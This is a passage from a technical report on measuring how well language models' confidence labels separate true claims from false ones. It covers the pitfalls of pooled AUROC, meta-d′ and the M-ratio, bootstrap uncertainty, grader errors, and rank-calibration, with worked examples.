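| True claim from the hard set, false claim from the easy set | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The pooled score mostly measures whether the labels show which set a question came from. Such labels are useful to someone who asks easy and hard questions in about the same proportions as the test, but not to someone who asks about only one subject and gets the same label every time.

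Pooling can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model makes the same 200 claims but calls 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones "certain" in each set. Its AUROC is 0.80 in the easy set, the hard set and the pool. This is much better than the first model in both sets, but worse in the pool. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group changes when the groups are combined, and therefore reports pooled AUROC only for completeness.

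AUROC on pooled question sets can largely reflect which set each question came from. *HalluPrism* (2026) pooled several sets of questions about images, most of which target one kind of error. A predictor that knew only which set a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.976, and adding the model's confidence raised it to only 0.986. Within individual sets, confidence had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82.

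Even within a single dataset, pooling scores from different parts can change which method ranks first. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared methods for detecting false answers on seven datasets, using detectors trained on one part of the data and tested on another. On six datasets, averaging the AUROCs of the parts favoured the same type of method as calculating one AUROC from all the scores pooled together. On the seventh, the method with the highest average AUROC, 0.731, scored 0.688 when pooled, behind another method at 0.728.

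When sets differ in difficulty, an evaluator should report a score for each one. A pooled score is also useful if the test has roughly the mix of questions that users will ask, but even then a comparison may depend on the exact mix. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalysed 35 confidence methods on 11,019 saved answers from four question sets. In one example, shifting about 13% of the weight between groups of questions was enough to put the weaker of two methods ahead by one AUROC point. In the data used to check this result, the shift needed was about 17%. To get a single score that gives no credit for telling the sets apart, an evaluator can count only the mixed pairs within each set.

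### Models with different accuracy

Two models that answer the same questions usually make different mistakes, so their AUROCs are computed from different sets of true and false claims. A model's AUROC can even fall when its answers become more accurate. Suppose a new version of Model A corrects the two false claims labeled "unsure" and labels the corrected claims "certain", while the other eight claims and their labels stay the same.

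| | Old Model A | New Model A |
|---|---|---|
| "certain" | 3 true, 1 false | 5 true, 1 false |
| "likely" | 2 true, 1 false | 2 true, 1 false |
| "unsure" | 1 true, 2 false | 1 true |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The new version is more accurate, and its labels are no worse on any claim. Its AUROC still falls because it corrected the false claims that were easiest to spot, and the remaining false claims have stronger labels.

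*The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes the same problem with two kinds of false answer. When both kinds are compared with the same true answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by each kind's share of the false answers. If a model's AUROC is 0.9 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second, its overall AUROC is 0.82 when 80% of its errors are of the first kind and 0.58 when only 20% are.

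One remedy is to have both models rank the same list of true and false claims instead of their own answers. Any difference in AUROC then comes from the rankings. But a model that knows more about the subject will usually rank the list better, so the score reflects knowledge as well as insight into its own mistakes. The method also assumes that a model judges statements supplied by someone else about as well as it judges its own.

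### Correcting for accuracy with meta-d′

Psychologists have developed another remedy for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose someone is judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each review gives her some amount of evidence. The amounts follow one bell curve for positive reviews and another, equally wide, for negative ones. She answers "positive" if the evidence is above a cut-off, and she is more confident the further it is from the cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime").

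The next table assumes that both kinds of review are equally common, that the cut-off is halfway between the curves, and that her confidence uses all the evidence. The AUROCs are new calculations from these assumptions.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

She uses her evidence perfectly in all three cases, but her AUROC rises as the task gets easier. Most of her remaining mistakes come from evidence close to the cut-off, where her confidence is low.

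Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found this pattern in people. Across three large datasets of two-choice perception tasks, AUROC was an average of 2.3 standard deviations higher for the easiest tasks than for the hardest, and gamma was about 3 standard deviations higher.

An evaluator can calculate d′ from the answers alone:

d′ = z(share of positive reviews called positive) − z(share of negative reviews called positive)

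Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Shares of 84% and 16% give 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone would need to produce the observed confidence ratings if she used all her evidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66, the table shows that a d′ of 1 would have been enough. Its meta-d′ is therefore about 1 and its M-ratio about 0.5. (In practice, a program fits meta-d′ to the numbers of right and wrong answers at each confidence level.)

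*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the", and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used at least 10,000 answers. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than its performance on the task should have allowed.

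AUROC followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks but the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative texts. When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, however, the two measures led to similar conclusions, even for the missing "the", where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models. Correcting for d′ therefore seems to matter most for comparisons across tasks.

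The M-ratio has limits even on two-choice tasks. Rahnev found that it fell slightly as tasks got easier, by about 0.2 standard deviations. It becomes unstable when d′ is close to 0, so Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1. Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate it, so it does not solve the problem of pooling. Rahnev also recommends at least 100 answers per person, and at least 400 for comparing individuals. Despite these limits, Rahnev considers the M-ratio a good default. Servajean and Servajean point out that the number of confidence levels can also affect it. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used meta-d′ to study how the choice of scale changes a model's ratings.

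Most tests of language models ask open questions, which don't have two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that if "right" and "wrong" are treated as the two answers, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of the study made this mistake.

Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness disappears once the confidence level is known. For Model A the figure is about 10%, before a correction for small samples. The measure does not assume bell curves and works for any kind of question, but it does not depend on the order of the labels, so a model that says "unsure" when it is right and "certain" when it is wrong would score as well as one that does the opposite. In Cacioli's test of four small models, the measure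 ranked them in the same order as AUROC on both question sets.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Counting pairs can make a test look much larger than it is. If 98 claims are true and 2 are false, there are 196 mixed pairs, but each includes one of the same two false claims. AUROC is then the average of two numbers, the shares of true claims that rank above each false claim. If all the true claims rank above the first false claim and half of them rank above the second, AUROC is 0.75. A different second false claim could have made it as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.

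Suppose a model puts 98 true claims and 2 false ones in random order. Its AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 around 0.5, and the model would have about an 8% chance of scoring 0.8 or more. If the 196 true-false pairs were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.04. Adding 900 true claims would only reduce it from 0.21 to 0.20. With 50 true and 50 false claims, it would be 0.06.

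An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling claims, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many claims as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping each claim's label and its mark. Some claims will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate AUROC for this new list.
3. Repeat these steps 1,000 or 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

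Resampling pairs instead would treat the 196 pairs as independent and make the range far too narrow.

With only two false claims, about 13% of the new lists would contain neither of them, so they would have no AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (2026) avoids this by drawing the true and false examples separately. One of its detectors had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA, with a range of 0.74 to 0.78. On a much smaller set, the same detector scored 0.87, but with a wider range of 0.73 to 0.97.

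Resampling cannot make up for mistakes missing from the test. If the test's only two false claims happened to rank at the bottom, every resampled list would have an AUROC of 1, and the range would suggest no uncertainty. The evaluator needs more false claims, which usually means asking more questions or harder ones.

The evaluator should keep related claims together when drawing the new lists. CoQA has several questions about each story, so a model that misunderstands a story may get all of its questions wrong. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* therefore treats the questions about each story as one unit. Claims from a single answer should also stay together, as should repeated answers to one question.

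To compare two methods or models, an evaluator should use the same questions for both in each draw and record the difference between their scores. Checking whether their separate ranges overlap is less sensitive, because both may do badly when a draw contains many difficult questions. Redrawing questions does not measure how scores vary when the model is asked again, which requires new answers.

### Errors in the marking

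This report has so far assumed that answers are marked correctly, but automatic graders make mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors unrelated to the model's confidence from errors that share a cause with it. Unrelated errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method of measuring confidence.

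This reassurance applies to methods that score the same answers, but not fully to models with different accuracy, as a short calculation (not a published result) shows. Suppose a grader gets 10% of marks wrong at random, and two models both have a real AUROC of 0.80. If half of the first model's claims are true, its measured AUROC is 0.74. If 90% of the second model's claims are true, its measured AUROC is 0.65. The second model's score drops more because it makes so few false claims that half of the claims marked false are actually true.

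Grading errors are more serious when their cause also affects the confidence signal. Some graders compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, so they tend to mark a long answer wrong even if it contains the right name. One common confidence signal multiplies the model's probabilities for each piece of the answer, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Because both penalize length, the signal seems better at detecting errors than it is.

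Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders with eight confidence methods, four models and four datasets. Which confidence method came first depended on the grader. Even answer length was competitive as a confidence signal when graders measured similarity to a reference answer, but it came last when language models did the grading. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language models' grades agreed best with the human marks and were least affected by length.

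The same problem could affect scores for confidence expressed in words, because hedges make answers longer. Suppose a model hedges half of its 50 true claims and half of its 50 false ones, so its hedges give no information about which claims are true and its AUROC is 0.50. If the grader wrongly marks 10 of the 25 hedged true claims as false, AUROC rises to 0.60.

Cacioli's study shows how much such a bias can matter. Its original grader accepted an answer only if it matched, or nearly matched, a listed answer. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that the grader had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because some models put the answer inside a longer sentence. Cacioli corrected the grader to accept these answers and recalculated the results for TriviaQA, using the model's average internal probability for its answer as the confidence signal.

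| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43% | 56% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 43% | 48% | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54% | 58% | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60% | 63% | 0.747 | 0.760 |

After the correction, Mistral fell from first place to third. Before it, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence appeared, without exception. That pattern weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. In a further check of seven models, people judged 18% of the answers the new grader rejected to be correct.

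Language models are better graders, but Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to grade answers and supply confidence could inflate the score, because the model may make the same mistakes in both tasks. They recommend checking any grader against human marks. When confidence is expressed in words, that check should compare the grader's error rates across labels or types of hedge. A grader that agrees with people 95% of the time can still distort the ranking if most of its errors are on hedged answers.

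### Overconfidence that leaves the order intact

Even a perfectly measured AUROC cannot show whether the labels are too strong. Suppose Model A replaces "certain" with "beyond doubt", "likely" with "certain", and "unsure" with "likely". Every pair keeps its order, so AUROC stays at 0.69 and the total penalty at 15. But only a third of the claims the model now calls "likely" are true. A user who trusted the words would check fewer claims and act on more false ones.

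GPT-5-mini comes close to this in the SimpleQA results of Tao and colleagues. When it wasn't told to hedge, its AUROC was 0.76 with refusals included, but on the questions it answered, the average gap between the confidence its wording conveyed and its accuracy was 48 percentage points. Asking it to hedge reduced the gap only to 34 points.

Detecting this kind of overconfidence requires information about how strong the words sound. Yeh and colleagues collect several ratings of each answer and measure how much the truth should surprise readers, giving more weight to ratings that agree. The average surprise was 2.93 for wrong answers with high, consistent ratings and 0.49 for wrong answers with somewhat lower, widely varying ratings. AUROC uses neither the strength of the ratings nor the agreement among them.

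### Accuracy by label

An evaluator can show overconfidence using only the model's labels and the answer key, by reporting how often the claims with each label are true. For Model A, 75% of the "certain" claims are true, 67% of the "likely" ones and 33% of the "unsure" ones. If Model A used "beyond doubt", "certain" and "likely" instead, the percentages would stay the same, and readers could judge whether the stronger words were justified.

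The evaluator should also give the number of claims behind each percentage, because percentages from small groups are unreliable. Three true claims out of four are compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 19% to 99%. With 75 out of 100, the range is about 65% to 83%. The percentages also depend on the questions, since the same label can be more reliable in an easy subject than in a hard one.

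### Rank-calibration

Accuracy by label can also show whether stronger labels go with higher accuracy. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a confidence measure rank-calibrated if average correctness rises with confidence at every level. To measure departures from this, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence. For each group, she calculates the share of the other groups with at least as much confidence and the share with at least as high an accuracy. The rank-calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two shares, weighted by group size.

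Huang and colleagues use groups of equal size, but Model A's labels can serve as groups. "Certain" ranks first in both confidence and accuracy, "likely" second and "unsure" third, so the error is 0. If instead two of the four "certain" claims and all three "likely" claims were true, "likely" would rank first in accuracy and "certain" second. The two shares would then differ by one half for these seven claims and be equal for the three "unsure" claims, so the error would be 0.35.

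For claims marked true or false, Huang and colleagues prove that a measure is rank-calibrated if and only if you can convert it into calibrated probabilities without changing the order of the claims. Model A's labels pass this test on its ten claims, because "certain" can become 75%, "likely" 67% and "unsure" 33%. They would fail if "likely" claims were true more often than "certain" ones, because "likely" would then need a higher probability than "certain".

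Rank-calibration is particularly useful when answers can be partly right, because it uses the average correctness of each group. AUROC instead requires a threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the choice can change which confidence signal scores best. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one signal looked worse than the others with a threshold below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8.

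Labels can have a rank-calibration error of 0 and still barely separate true claims from false ones. This would happen if "certain", "likely" and "unsure" claims were true 61%, 60% and 59% of the time. Models A and B both have an error of 0 but different AUROCs. When groups differ little in accuracy, chance can also put them in the wrong order, and Huang and colleagues say their estimate still lacks a thorough statistical analysis. Like AUROC, the error stays the same if a model replaces all its labels with stronger ones.

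### Decisions that need a probability

Someone who has time to check only three claims can use a ranking to choose them. But a ranking isn't enough to decide whether a claim needs checking at all, because that depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much harm it would do if it were false.

Suppose checking a claim costs $10 and always catches an error, while acting on a false claim costs $100. Checking is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being false. A quarter of Model A's "certain" claims are false, so a user who trusted these figures would check everything. If acting on a false claim cost only $20, the threshold would be 50%, and only the "unsure" claims would be worth checking, even though Model A's ranking would be the same.

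Rankings also don't show which model to believe when Model A and Model B give different answers to a question and both say "certain". Their accuracy by label gives some guidance, since 75% of Model A's "certain" claims are true, compared with 67% of Model B's. But those percentages are based on only four and nine claims, respectively, so a careful user would look up the answer.
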